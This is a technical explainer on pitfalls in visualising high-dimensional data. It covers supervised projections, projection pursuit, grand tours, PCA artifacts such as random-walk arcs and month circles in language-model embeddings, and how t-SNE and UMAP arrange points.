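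Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, it weights each one by the difference between the group means divided by the variance within the groups. The weights become 2/0.04 = 50 and 1.4/100 = 0.014, and the groups are ten standard deviations apart again. A linear probe, a classifier that learns weights for predicting the label, can also learn to ignore a noisy coordinate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the probe's axis separated the batches in their model visibly better than the difference of means did.

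Their main plot nevertheless uses an axis drawn from the mean of the first of the six batches to the mean of the last. This choice guarantees that those two means lie far apart, so their positions are weak evidence. The means of the other four batches also fell between them in the right order, which would happen by chance at most 1 time in 24. This happened in four separate training runs, two of which were not used to make the axis. An axis made only from batches 5 and 6 also put the earlier batches in order, though axes made from two neighbouring early batches got a few positions wrong.

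Such checks are necessary because, with enough dimensions, a supervised axis can separate any groups whatsoever. Take n points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Toss a coin for each point to give it a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for weights w and a constant b such that

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every point. These are n equations with d + 1 unknowns, and for points in general position they always have a solution if d is at least n − 1. On a page, for instance, a line can separate any one of three points from the other two. The projection puts every +1 point on one spot and every −1 point on another, so the plot shows two perfect clusters for labels that mean nothing. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this complete data piling.

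Lee's 85 prompts are far fewer than their 2,560 dimensions. There are about 4 × 10^25 ways to divide them into two labelled groups, and for each one some plane separates the groups. This can happen with larger samples too, because separating the groups is easier than piling them up. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) recounts a classical result that puts the limit for random points at about twice the number of dimensions. In 2,560 dimensions, that is roughly 5,000 points with random labels.

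Two-dimensional plots are just as easy to fake. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that if d is at least n − 1, some projection of the data matches any flat arrangement of n dots, apart from its size and orientation. They demonstrated this with 400 photographs of faces. They also found a projection of 62 tissue samples, each with measurements of 2,000 genes, that cleanly separates tumours from normal tissue. When they kept only ten randomly chosen genes, they could no longer match every arrangement, but the two groups still looked separate.

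The main remedy is to choose the axis using some of the points and judge it on the held-out rest. An axis that fits coin-toss labels does no better than guessing on held-out points. These points must not be mere rewordings of the ones used to choose the axis. Lee's prompts came in 17 families, each with several wordings of one case, and Lee kept whole families together so that a probe could not train on one wording and be tested on another. The best probe for telling coherent statements from the rest scored 0.79 at layer 18, compared with 0.5 for guessing, although the PCA plot for that layer shows no clean clusters.

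The other remedy is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, to see what scores arise by chance. Lee shuffled labels within families 1,999 times and got a P value of 0.0005, which rose to 0.0175 after a correction for having tried 35 depths in the network, since picking the best layer is also a search. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their probes on names they had not been trained on, and accuracy fell to 50% when they shuffled the labels.

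Neither remedy catches a flaw in the labels. In Lee's study every coherent statement was also a control, so the probe might have detected something about how Lee wrote controls. Classifiers given only the words or the prompt length scored close to chance, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. An intervention is needed to show that.

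### Searching for unusual views

Projection pursuit needs no labels. A computer tries many directions and keeps those along which the data look least like a Gaussian bell curve, because most directions show one. According to *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008), if high-dimensional vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, most one-dimensional projections of them look close to Gaussian, whatever structure the data contain.

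Excess kurtosis is a common measure of departure from a Gaussian. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. A Gaussian scores 0, and the lowest possible score is −2, for data that take two values equally often. In the example with two groups, the informative coordinate scores about −1.85, while the unrelated coordinates score 0 if they are Gaussian. A search for low kurtosis therefore finds the coordinate that PCA ranks last.

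But the search also finds groups in pure noise. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, proved that for an even number n of points, once there are at least n − 1 dimensions of Gaussian noise, some direction within the noise scores exactly −2. This is data piling again. However the points are split into two equal halves, some direction projects each half onto a single spot. Real groups have some spread and score worse, so the search picks the fake ones. Having somewhat more points than dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues explain that noise has non-Gaussian views whenever the two numbers are comparable, and that these views disappear only when points vastly outnumber dimensions.

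Projecting held-out data onto a fake view reveals that it is fake, because the new points form an ordinary bell curve. But this check doesn't help the search find the real view. Grozavescu and Girolami recommend searching in fewer dimensions, ideally in a subspace already known to contain the signal. If that subspace is unknown, PCA can estimate it, but PCA may discard the groups if some unrelated direction has more variance. In the example, keeping only the top two components would discard them.

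### Rotating through many views

Another option is to show the viewer many projections. An early system called PRIM-9 let users rotate data by hand, and in 1985 Daniel Asimov introduced the Grand Tour, which automates the rotation. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) describes the method. The software picks a random pair of perpendicular axes, then another, and moves smoothly from one pair to the next, redrawing the dots at each step. A guided tour uses projection pursuit to choose the pairs instead of picking them at random.

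A tour works much better in ten dimensions than in thousands. If the interesting structure lies along one direction, a random plane has a 1 in 2^(d−2) chance of coming within 30° of it, where d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions that is 1 in 256, so a tour with one fresh view per second would typically find the structure within minutes. In 100 dimensions the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10^29.

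People therefore usually reduce the data with PCA before starting a tour. *dtour* (2026) is a browser tool that can animate five million points smoothly on a laptop. It offers a tour that shows the first and second components, then the second and third, and so on. The groups in the example, which lie on the third component, would appear at the second stop.

The final layer of a digit classifier has only ten dimensions, one for the probability of each digit. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Distill, 2020), Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used the method to watch such a network train on MNIST. PCA is little help there because a perfect classifier puts equal numbers of images at ten equidistant corners, so nine components each hold 11% of the variance and no pair captures more than another.

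In the animation, the network learned eight of the digits early. Images of the digit 1 abruptly moved to their own corner at epoch 14 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and images of 7 did the same at epoch 21. The overall error curve flattened and then dropped at about those times, but it did not show why. Separate error curves for each digit would have shown the cause, but someone would first have had to think of splitting the data by digit.

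The jumps were easy to see because the projection is linear. Write h₀ to h₉ for the spots on the page where complete confidence in each digit would land. An image with probabilities p₀ to p₉ then appears at

p₀h₀ + p₁h₁ + … + p₉h₉

which is a weighted average of the ten spots. A dot's position depends only on that image's own probabilities, so if the view stays fixed and only the 1s change, only the 1s move. Li and colleagues made t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same epochs, and there nearly all the dots moved, because those methods position each dot in relation to the others.

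The formula also means that the plot can show which classes the network confuses. On a similar dataset of clothing photographs, dots for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots mostly lay along the edges of a triangle, so the network usually confused only two kinds of shoe at a time. Dots for pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which suggests confusion among all three. A dot inside a triangle could also represent a different mixture of classes, because the plot reduces ten numbers to two. Rotating the view distinguishes these cases, since a mixture of only the three classes stays inside their triangle from every angle, while any other dot falls outside it in some views.

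## Why PCA plots show loops, arcs and spirals

PCA often turns an ordered series of vectors, such as a network's parameters during training or one token's activations from layer to layer, into a smooth arc, loop or spiral. Some of these curves reflect how a network represents something. But PCA also produces them from random walks, in which each point is the previous point plus random noise.

### A random walk seen through PCA

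A random walk starts at the origin and adds a random vector at every step:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

On a flat page the walk is a jagged scribble. A walk in thousands of dimensions looks just as jagged when projected onto two axes chosen at random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that it looks completely different through PCA. If the dimensions far outnumber the n steps, the walk's position on component k after t steps is proportional to

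(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, so a flat plot explains 76% of the variance of a process with no preferred direction.

The first component is half a wave, so the walk seems to cross the page steadily from one side to the other. The second is a full wave, which goes from top to bottom and back. Plotting the two against each other gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Plotting the second component against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. Both are Lissajous curves, which come from plotting one wave against another. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the predicted and actual components mostly differed by less than the thickness of the plotted lines.

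Random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the proof can treat them as exactly perpendicular with length 1. By Pythagoras, the positions at times s and t are then √|s − t| apart. A PCA plot depends only on the distances between the points, and these distances are not random, so every such walk gives the same plot, up to flips. The distances are also symmetric under shifts in time, since moving s and t by the same amount leaves |s − t| unchanged.

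The link between the symmetry and waves is the table of inner products between all pairs of centred positions, with one row and one column per time step. The eigenvectors of this table give the positions of the points along the principal components. If time ran in a circle, with the last step followed by the first, each row would be the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a table is called a circulant matrix. Multiplying a wave by it adds up shifted copies of the wave. Because the shifts to the left and right balance, the sum is the same wave, only taller or shorter. The eigenvectors are therefore waves, also known as Fourier modes, and slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because positions close in time are alike.

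An ordinary walk does not return to its start, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use the circulant matrix as an approximation for long walks. The shape of the plot still depends on whether the walk returns. If it does, its components are waves that come in pairs, a cosine and a sine with equal variance, and plotting the top two gives a circle. The plot of an open walk is an arc instead, because its components are half-waves with unequal variances.

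### Training runs and paths through layers

Researchers have often plotted a network's training by saving its parameters at many steps and running PCA on them. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123, 2020) notes that a 2016 paper using this method reported oscillations and Lissajous curves that were hard to explain, and that a 1994 book on human genetics had reported similar periodic patterns in PCA of genetic data.

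Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested how closely real training resembles a random walk by training ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. They recorded all the parameters for 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. PCA on 25 million coordinates was not feasible, so they first randomly projected them to 30,000 dimensions. The curves from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component held even more of the variance, as it would if the walk also drifted in a constant direction. A linear classifier behaved more like a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point, and late in training its higher components were mostly noise.

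ResNet was certainly learning, since it reached 71% accuracy on images held out from training, but the plot can't be used to tell this learning from random wandering. A large share of variance in two components is therefore weak evidence that training takes place in a plane. The second component is especially easy to misread because it starts high, falls and rises again, which can look as if the network lost a skill halfway through training and then regained it.

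The same caution applies to a token's path through a transformer. If the layers' updates to the residual stream are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, PCA puts the early and late layers at one end of the second axis and the middle layers at the other, regardless of what the layers compute.

### Smooth signals and small delays

Randomness isn't necessary either. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that data that change smoothly over time or space also yield wave-shaped components, even if nothing in them oscillates. In a commentary on this result, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording compare PCA to a filter that keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. Many different signals look alike after such filtering, so very different datasets can have similar components.

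Small delays between measurements have a related effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) works through a case in which every brain cell follows the same signal z(t), a single bump. Cell i has its own strength aᵢ and its own small time shift τᵢ, so its activity is

xᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump. Without the shifts, all the data would lie on one line. Unequal shifts add another direction, with weights aᵢτᵢ, along which the data follow the slope. The slope is positive as the bump rises, zero at the top and negative as it falls. A plot of slope against height therefore leaves the origin, goes round a loop and returns, although every cell simply rose and fell once. The paper suspects that some components of its own recordings arose this way, because the recordings of different cells came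 from different sessions. Neurons in a language model could produce the same loop by responding to one event in the text a few tokens apart.

Phantom oscillations have a recognisable pattern. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper examines the vectors that a network trained on nuclear physics learned for different numbers of protons. The top two components separate even numbers from odd ones, among other things. The even-odd split alternates with every added proton, so it has the highest possible frequency, and smoothness alone would put it in the last component. Finding it in the top two is fairly good evidence of real structure.

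### The circle of months

Language models' vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. In this case the circle comes from the text the models learn from, according to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Their theory concerns word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is

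M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_i is the probability of word i and P_ij the probability that both words occur within a short stretch of text. M_ij is zero if the words occur independently and positive if they occur together more often than that. Given enough dimensions, training makes the inner product of two words' vectors approximately equal to M_ij.

Suppose that M_ij depends only on the time between months i and j, so that January and February co-occur as strongly as November and December. Because January follows December, the table of inner products is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

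A small example shows what PCA does with this. Give each month a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the months before and after, and 0 with the rest. Take a wave with one peak a year, cos(30°m) for month m. Multiplying it by the table adds half of each neighbour's value to the month's own:

cos(30°m) + ½cos(30°(m − 1)) + ½cos(30°(m + 1)) = (1 + cos 30°) cos(30°m)

The wave is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.866. Shifting it by three months turns the cosine into a sine, which has the same eigenvalue by symmetry. A wave with k peaks a year has the eigenvalue 1 + cos(30°k). All twelve eigenvalues add up to 12, and centring removes the constant wave's eigenvalue of 2, leaving 10. The top two components therefore account for 2 × 1.866/10 = 37% of the variance. Plotting the cosine against the sine puts the months on a circle, 30° apart.

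| Component | Long open random walk | Long closed random walk | Months example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 30% | 19% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 19% |
| 3 | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% | 15% |

This circle shows the months in the right order but distorts the distances between them, because the plot discards the other 63% of the variance. In the original space, January is equally far from March and July, because its similarity with both is 0. In the plot, July is twice as far away as March. Opposite months are nearly four times as far apart as neighbouring ones in the plot, but only 1.4 times as far apart in the original space.

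Real text roughly fits the assumption. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how often months occur together in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average for each gap between months accounted for 87% of the variation among pairs. In the first plane of the resulting vectors, successive months were typically 31° apart.

Karkada and colleagues also tested the cause by changing the data. They took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia text, removed every entry that paired one month with another, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the plot leaves out May, which has other meanings) because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year affects a large part of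 the table, and deleting the few entries between months has little effect. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

This is strong evidence about word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that their internal vectors closely match the predicted curves. The theory doesn't cover the effect of context in those models. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

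### Ripples

The circle uses only the slowest pair of waves. In the months example, the next pair peaks twice a year and accounts for 30% of the variance. Plotted alone, this pair gives a circle that the months go round twice, with January and July on the same spot. Adding one of its waves to the first circle as a height gives a loop that rises and falls twice, like the rim of a saddle-shaped crisp. The ripples that researchers see in 3D plots are these higher harmonics of the basic circle.

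Ripples also appear when many points have to fit into a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how a language model counts the characters in a line, illustrated this in 2025 with 150 vectors, each similar only to its near neighbours, which they squeezed from 150 dimensions into 5. The effect is easy to calculate for a closed ring. The five dimensions hold a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. If these have equal weight, the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ becomes

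(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ)/5

The similarity starts at 1, falls to 0 at 30 places along the ring and to −0.25 at about 44 places, then rises to 0.2 on the far side, 75 places away. The original vectors had no such ups and downs in similarity. They appear because five dimensions are too few to include the faster waves that would cancel them.

The faster waves help tell neighbouring points apart, since a wave with more peaks changes more from one point to the next. They also help a linear probe read off a point's position. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe can combine the waves to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and that the approximation improves with more waves.

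Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, which is what both word embeddings and language models show. In the text, the co-occurrence of two years falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. Correlations also fall off exponentially in a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point, the process that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared with their linear classifier. PCA produces the same curves for both if the rate of decay is the same. The shape alone therefore cannot show whether a curve reflects the meaning of the years or a random process with some memory.

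### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory beyond steps along a line or around a ring. They found that any symmetry in how a set of words co-occur determines which patterns the components can follow, and the text determines how much variance each pattern accounts for.

Musical chords are one example. How often two chords occur together should stay the same when both move up by the same interval, and also under a kind of mirror reflection that swaps major and minor chords. A co-occurrence table that obeys both rules exactly has only 19 free numbers. In 371 Bach chorales, such a table explained 82% of the variation in co-occurrence among the 24 major and minor chords, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure. The theory then predicts that the leading plane contains the circle of fifths, the standard arrangement of chords in Western harmony.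 The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98.

For stars and constellations, the symmetry is rotation of the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the components follow spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three harmonics that vary most slowly place the objects on a globe. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found such a globe in language models' activations for 188 objects. Storan and colleagues later reanalysed the data and also found the predicted faster-varying harmonics in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, positions on the globe matched the real sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects.

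The evidence that this globe comes from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues found a rough version of it in four stargazing guides, with a match of 0.55 compared with 0.22 after shuffling. But they had picked these four out of 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them correlated with real positions in the sky. Wikipedia text more than a hundred times as long showed no such correlation. The researchers suggest that Mistral was trained on far more stargazing material, which is plausible but hard to check.

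### Shape, cause and use

A curve in a PCA plot raises three separate questions: whether the shape is in the data, what caused it, and whether the model uses it. For the months, the shape is in the data, and text statistics are a good explanation for it. This doesn't establish that a model uses the circle, for example by moving halfway round it to work out which month comes six months after August.

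Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding six and eight (August's number) to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The addition relies on features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits ordinary decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. The model uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for sums with other cyclic concepts. Although this task seems well suited to the circle of months, the model doesn't use the circle to solve it. The model may use the circle for some other purpose, but this task doesn't show that.

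Not every Lissajous-like curve is an artifact. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to continue sequences of examples, each sequence following a hidden linear rule from a fixed set. The size of the set varied between training runs. A transformer could learn a general method that works for any rule, or memorise the rules in its set. The researchers described each saved version of a model by its 8,192 predictions on 512 test sequences and ran PCA on all the runs together. With sets of intermediate size, the path in the PCA plot first bent towards the general method and then turned towards memorisation.

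Carroll and colleagues caution that a turning point in such a curve need not mean anything. They trust theirs because they separately measured the models' error on unfamiliar rules, which reached its minimum and then rose again, as it should if the models were abandoning a general method. Two other features of the plot support this reading. They worked out where each ideal solution would lie and added these points only after PCA had fixed the axes, so the axes were not chosen to make the path approach them. How much the path bent also depended on the number of rules, which a plain random walk would not explain.

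### Comparison with a matched random process

The best way to avoid reading too much into a curve is to run the same analysis on a random process that resembles the data in every way except the one of interest. hardmath123's post includes a few lines of Python for a walk of 200 steps in 1,024 dimensions. This shows what a pure random walk looks like, but a fair comparison should also match the data's number of points, step lengths, and any centring, rescaling or averaging.

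A simple way to test whether a training run or a path through layers drifts is to compute the steps between successive points, flip the sign of each by a coin toss, and add them up again. The new path has steps of the same lengths but no consistent direction. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range for the share of variance in each component when there is no drift. If the first component's share is larger for the real path than for nearly all the random ones, the real path probably drifts. To test whether a turn is meaningful, it is better to keep the signs and shuffle the order of the steps, because this preserves the start, the end and the overall drift.

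Neither procedure preserves correlations between successive steps. Many training methods create such correlations through momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that momentum moves variance towards the top components in a walk of limited length, so the random process needs momentum too.

A common alternative is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the points. This removes any dependence of each point on earlier ones and spreads the variance far more evenly over the components, so almost any random walk would look highly significant by comparison. Shuffling the labels has a similar weakness. When Storan and colleagues shuffled the names of the months, the average match with the predicted positions fell from 0.96 to 0.35, which shows that calendar order matters, but a random walk labelled by time would also pass this test.

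An open random walk with twelve points is a stricter comparison for the months. Its successive points are also close together, but its first component has about four times the variance of its second, and December is farther from January than any other month is. A closed circle whose first two components have nearly equal variance is therefore evidence of a yearly cycle, not just of similarity between successive months.

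## How t-SNE and UMAP arrange points by their neighbours

PCA calculates each point's position as a weighted sum of its coordinates. t-SNE and UMAP, the two most popular neighbour maps, have no such formula, and their axes have no meaning. The software starts with a rough layout, compares which dots are close on the page with which points are close in the data, and moves the dots to improve the match. The details of this comparison determine what a reader can learn from the map.

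### Neighbour probabilities

The name t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, and the method comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It first turns the distances from each point into probabilities. The probability that point xᵢ picks xⱼ as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except xᵢ. The top of the fraction is a Gaussian curve of width σᵢ centred on xᵢ, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

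Users control the widths by choosing a perplexity, defined as 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of a point's probabilities. Perplexity measures a point's effective number of neighbours, so a point that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The software searches for the σᵢ that gives each point the chosen perplexity, which makes the Gaussians narrow where data are dense and wide where they are sparse. Typical values are between 5 and 50, and most programs use 30 by default.

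In an example with 100 points in two clusters of 50, the squared distance is 1 between any two points in the same cluster and 4 between any two in different clusters. For each point, t-SNE with 2σ² = 1 gives every neighbour in the same cluster e³ (about 20) times the probability of one in the other cluster. The point's own cluster gets about 95% of the total probability, and the perplexity is about 60.

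The last step is to average the two directions and divide by the number of points, n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

These values add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. The probabilities from each point to the others total 1, however remote the point is, so its pᵢⱼ add up to at least 1/(2n). Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this minimum because otherwise almost nothing would determine an outlier's position on the map.

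### The crowding problem

An earlier method, SNE, also used a Gaussian for the distances on the page. It tended to squash the points into the middle of the map, which van der Maaten and Hinton attribute to what they call the crowding problem.

If the data fill ten dimensions evenly, a ball of radius 2r around a point contains 2^10 = 1,024 times as many points as a ball of radius r. On the page, doubling the radius multiplies the area by only four. If the close neighbours keep their true distances and the dots are equally dense everywhere, the points within 2r need a disc of radius 32r on the page. Many moderately distant points must therefore sit much too far away. In SNE, each of these distant points exerts a slight pull, and together the pulls draw the clusters into one another.

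The remedy in t-SNE is a curve with a heavier tail, one that falls off slowly with distance. For dots yᵢ and yⱼ on the page, the map probability is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is where the "t" in t-SNE comes from. The table gives the distance on the page at which each curve falls to a given fraction of its peak.

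| Fraction of the peak | Gaussian (SNE) | Heavy-tailed curve (t-SNE) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/100 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.6 | 31.6 |

Close neighbours stay about where they were, while less similar points can move many times farther out and still have the right probability. This makes room on the page, but by design it also stretches the distances between clusters.

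### Moving the dots

The mismatch between data and map is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is lopsided. Placing true neighbours far apart (large p, small q) costs a lot. Placing strangers close together costs little, and only because the q values must add up to 1, so strangers use up probability that neighbours need.

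The software reduces the mismatch by gradient descent, a series of small downhill steps. The gradient for dot yᵢ is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Each pair of dots behaves as if joined by a spring. The spring pulls if p is larger than q, meaning that the dots are too far apart for their similarity in the data, and pushes if q is larger. The original method starts the dots in a tiny random cloud. During the first steps, called early exaggeration, the software multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, originally 4 and now usually 12, which strengthens the pulls so that neighbours can move together.

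The procedure can get stuck in a layout that no small step improves, so different starts can give different maps. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) ran a standard version of t-SNE on points along a simple line in 3D. The random start left parts of the line tangled, and later steps could not untangle them.

t-SNE did well on clustered data from the beginning. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 MNIST images without using the labels, and the ten digit classes separated almost perfectly. They also tested a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point, using a variant of t-SNE that computed the probabilities from all 60,000 images. The classifier's error rate was 5.13% with the two map coordinates and 5.75% with the original 784 pixels, so the map lost nothing important for this task.

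### UMAP

UMAP stands for uniform manifold approximation and projection. *UMAP* (2018), the paper by Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville that introduced it, derives the method from algebraic topology, but the computation is a graph layout. The software links each point to its k nearest neighbours, usually 15, and gives each link a weight

w(j|i) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d is the distance and ρᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour, whose link therefore has weight 1. The width σᵢ makes a point's weights add up to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The two directions combine into a single weight,

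wᵢⱼ = w(j|i) + w(i|j) − w(j|i) w(i|j)

and all other pairs have weight zero.

On the page, the similarity of two dots a distance r apart is vᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + a r^(2b)). With a = b = 1 this is t-SNE's curve before normalisation. UMAP never makes its similarities add up to 1. Its stated aim is to minimise the cross-entropy

−Σ [wᵢⱼ ln vᵢⱼ + (1 − wᵢⱼ) ln(1 − vᵢⱼ)]

The first term pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. Ten thousand points have about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them unlinked, so computing every push is slow. UMAP saves time with negative sampling. Each time it pulls a linked pair together, it pushes one of the two dots away from a few others picked at random, usually five.

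This shortcut matters more than the topology. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated that it changes the average weight of a push from nearly 1 to about 5 × log₂ k / n, where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of points. For 10,000 points and 15 neighbours that is roughly 1/500, so UMAP does not minimise its published loss function. They demonstrated this with 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needs no reduction, and started UMAP from the correct picture. UMAP shrank the band of the ring almost to a thin line. Under the published loss function, where lower is better, that result scored about 70,000, while a layout with every point infinitely far from every other scored about 63,000. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) likewise reports that using the published function in full produces too much repulsion.

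The exact weights also matter little. When Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the positive weights on data from worm cells, so that the strongest links became the weakest, the map looked about as good as before. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, replaced the probabilities in t-SNE with a list of each point's 15 nearest neighbours and got almost the same map of MNIST. They also found that multiplying t-SNE's attraction by about 4 gives a map much like UMAP's. The clusters become smaller, the white space grows, and similar digits such as 4, 7 and 9 gather into groups.

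Much of the white space in a UMAP plot therefore comes from a setting of the algorithm. When de Bodt and colleagues mapped Wikipedia, the PCA plot was a blur. UMAP separated the large topics more clearly than t-SNE, which brought out small ones such as individual countries. Neither plot is the single correct one, since weaker attraction suits small clusters and stronger attraction suits continuous shapes.

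### When clusters in the data appear in the map

For t-SNE there are proofs that it finds clusters under suitable conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger studied the early exaggeration phase. They assume that any two points in the same cluster have

pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10 n × cluster size)

In the example with two clusters of 50, the within-cluster values are nearly ten times this minimum. The result also requires a small starting cloud and a suitable combination of step size and exaggeration, which the usual settings provide for up to roughly 20,000 points. Under these conditions, the diameter of each cluster on the page shrinks exponentially to a limit that depends on how much of its points' probability is assigned to other clusters. It shrinks because strong pulls within the cluster repeatedly average its dots' positions, much as heat evens out in a metal plate.

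That theorem does not rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start, and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, later proved that clusters stay apart with high probability under stronger conditions. Squared distances within a cluster must be concentrated around one value, and those between clusters must be somewhat larger. The proof tracks the centre of each cluster and shows that the centres stay apart while the clusters shrink. In the resulting map, any two dots from one cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside that cluster.

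For this, round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions need centres only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the points of each cluster lie about √d from its centre. Such a small separation is enough because of distance concentration. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between two points in one standard Gaussian cluster averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. If the centres of two clusters are 30 apart, squared distances between points in different clusters are larger by about 900, or five standard deviations. A point's nearest neighbours then nearly all come from its own cluster, even though it lies about 64 from that cluster's centre and the two centres are only 30 apart. A random projection to two dimensions would mix these clusters.

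Less has been proved about UMAP than about t-SNE, and the review *Manifold learning* (2023) describes UMAP's theory as still very limited. Even for t-SNE, the theorems show only that clusters of a certain kind in the data produce clusters in the map. People reading a map need to infer in the other direction, but clusters in the map do not guarantee clusters in the data.

### The same map from much weaker clusters

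Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build their argument on a simple fact about the first formula in this section. Add a constant C to every squared distance between different points. Each Gaussian term becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities at any given width are therefore unchanged, and the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity finds the same σᵢ. All the pᵢⱼ are then the same too, so t-SNE draws the same map if it starts from the same positions.

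To measure what this does to the clusters, the paper uses the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 if there is no separation.

In the example, the squared distances are 1 and 4, so the distances are 1 and 2, and the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 96 makes the squared distances 97 and 100 and the distances 9.85 and 10, so the score falls to about 0.015. Members of the other cluster were twice as far away as members of the point's own cluster, and now they are 1.5% farther. Yet members of its own cluster are still e³ times as likely to be picked, because the squared distances still differ by 3.

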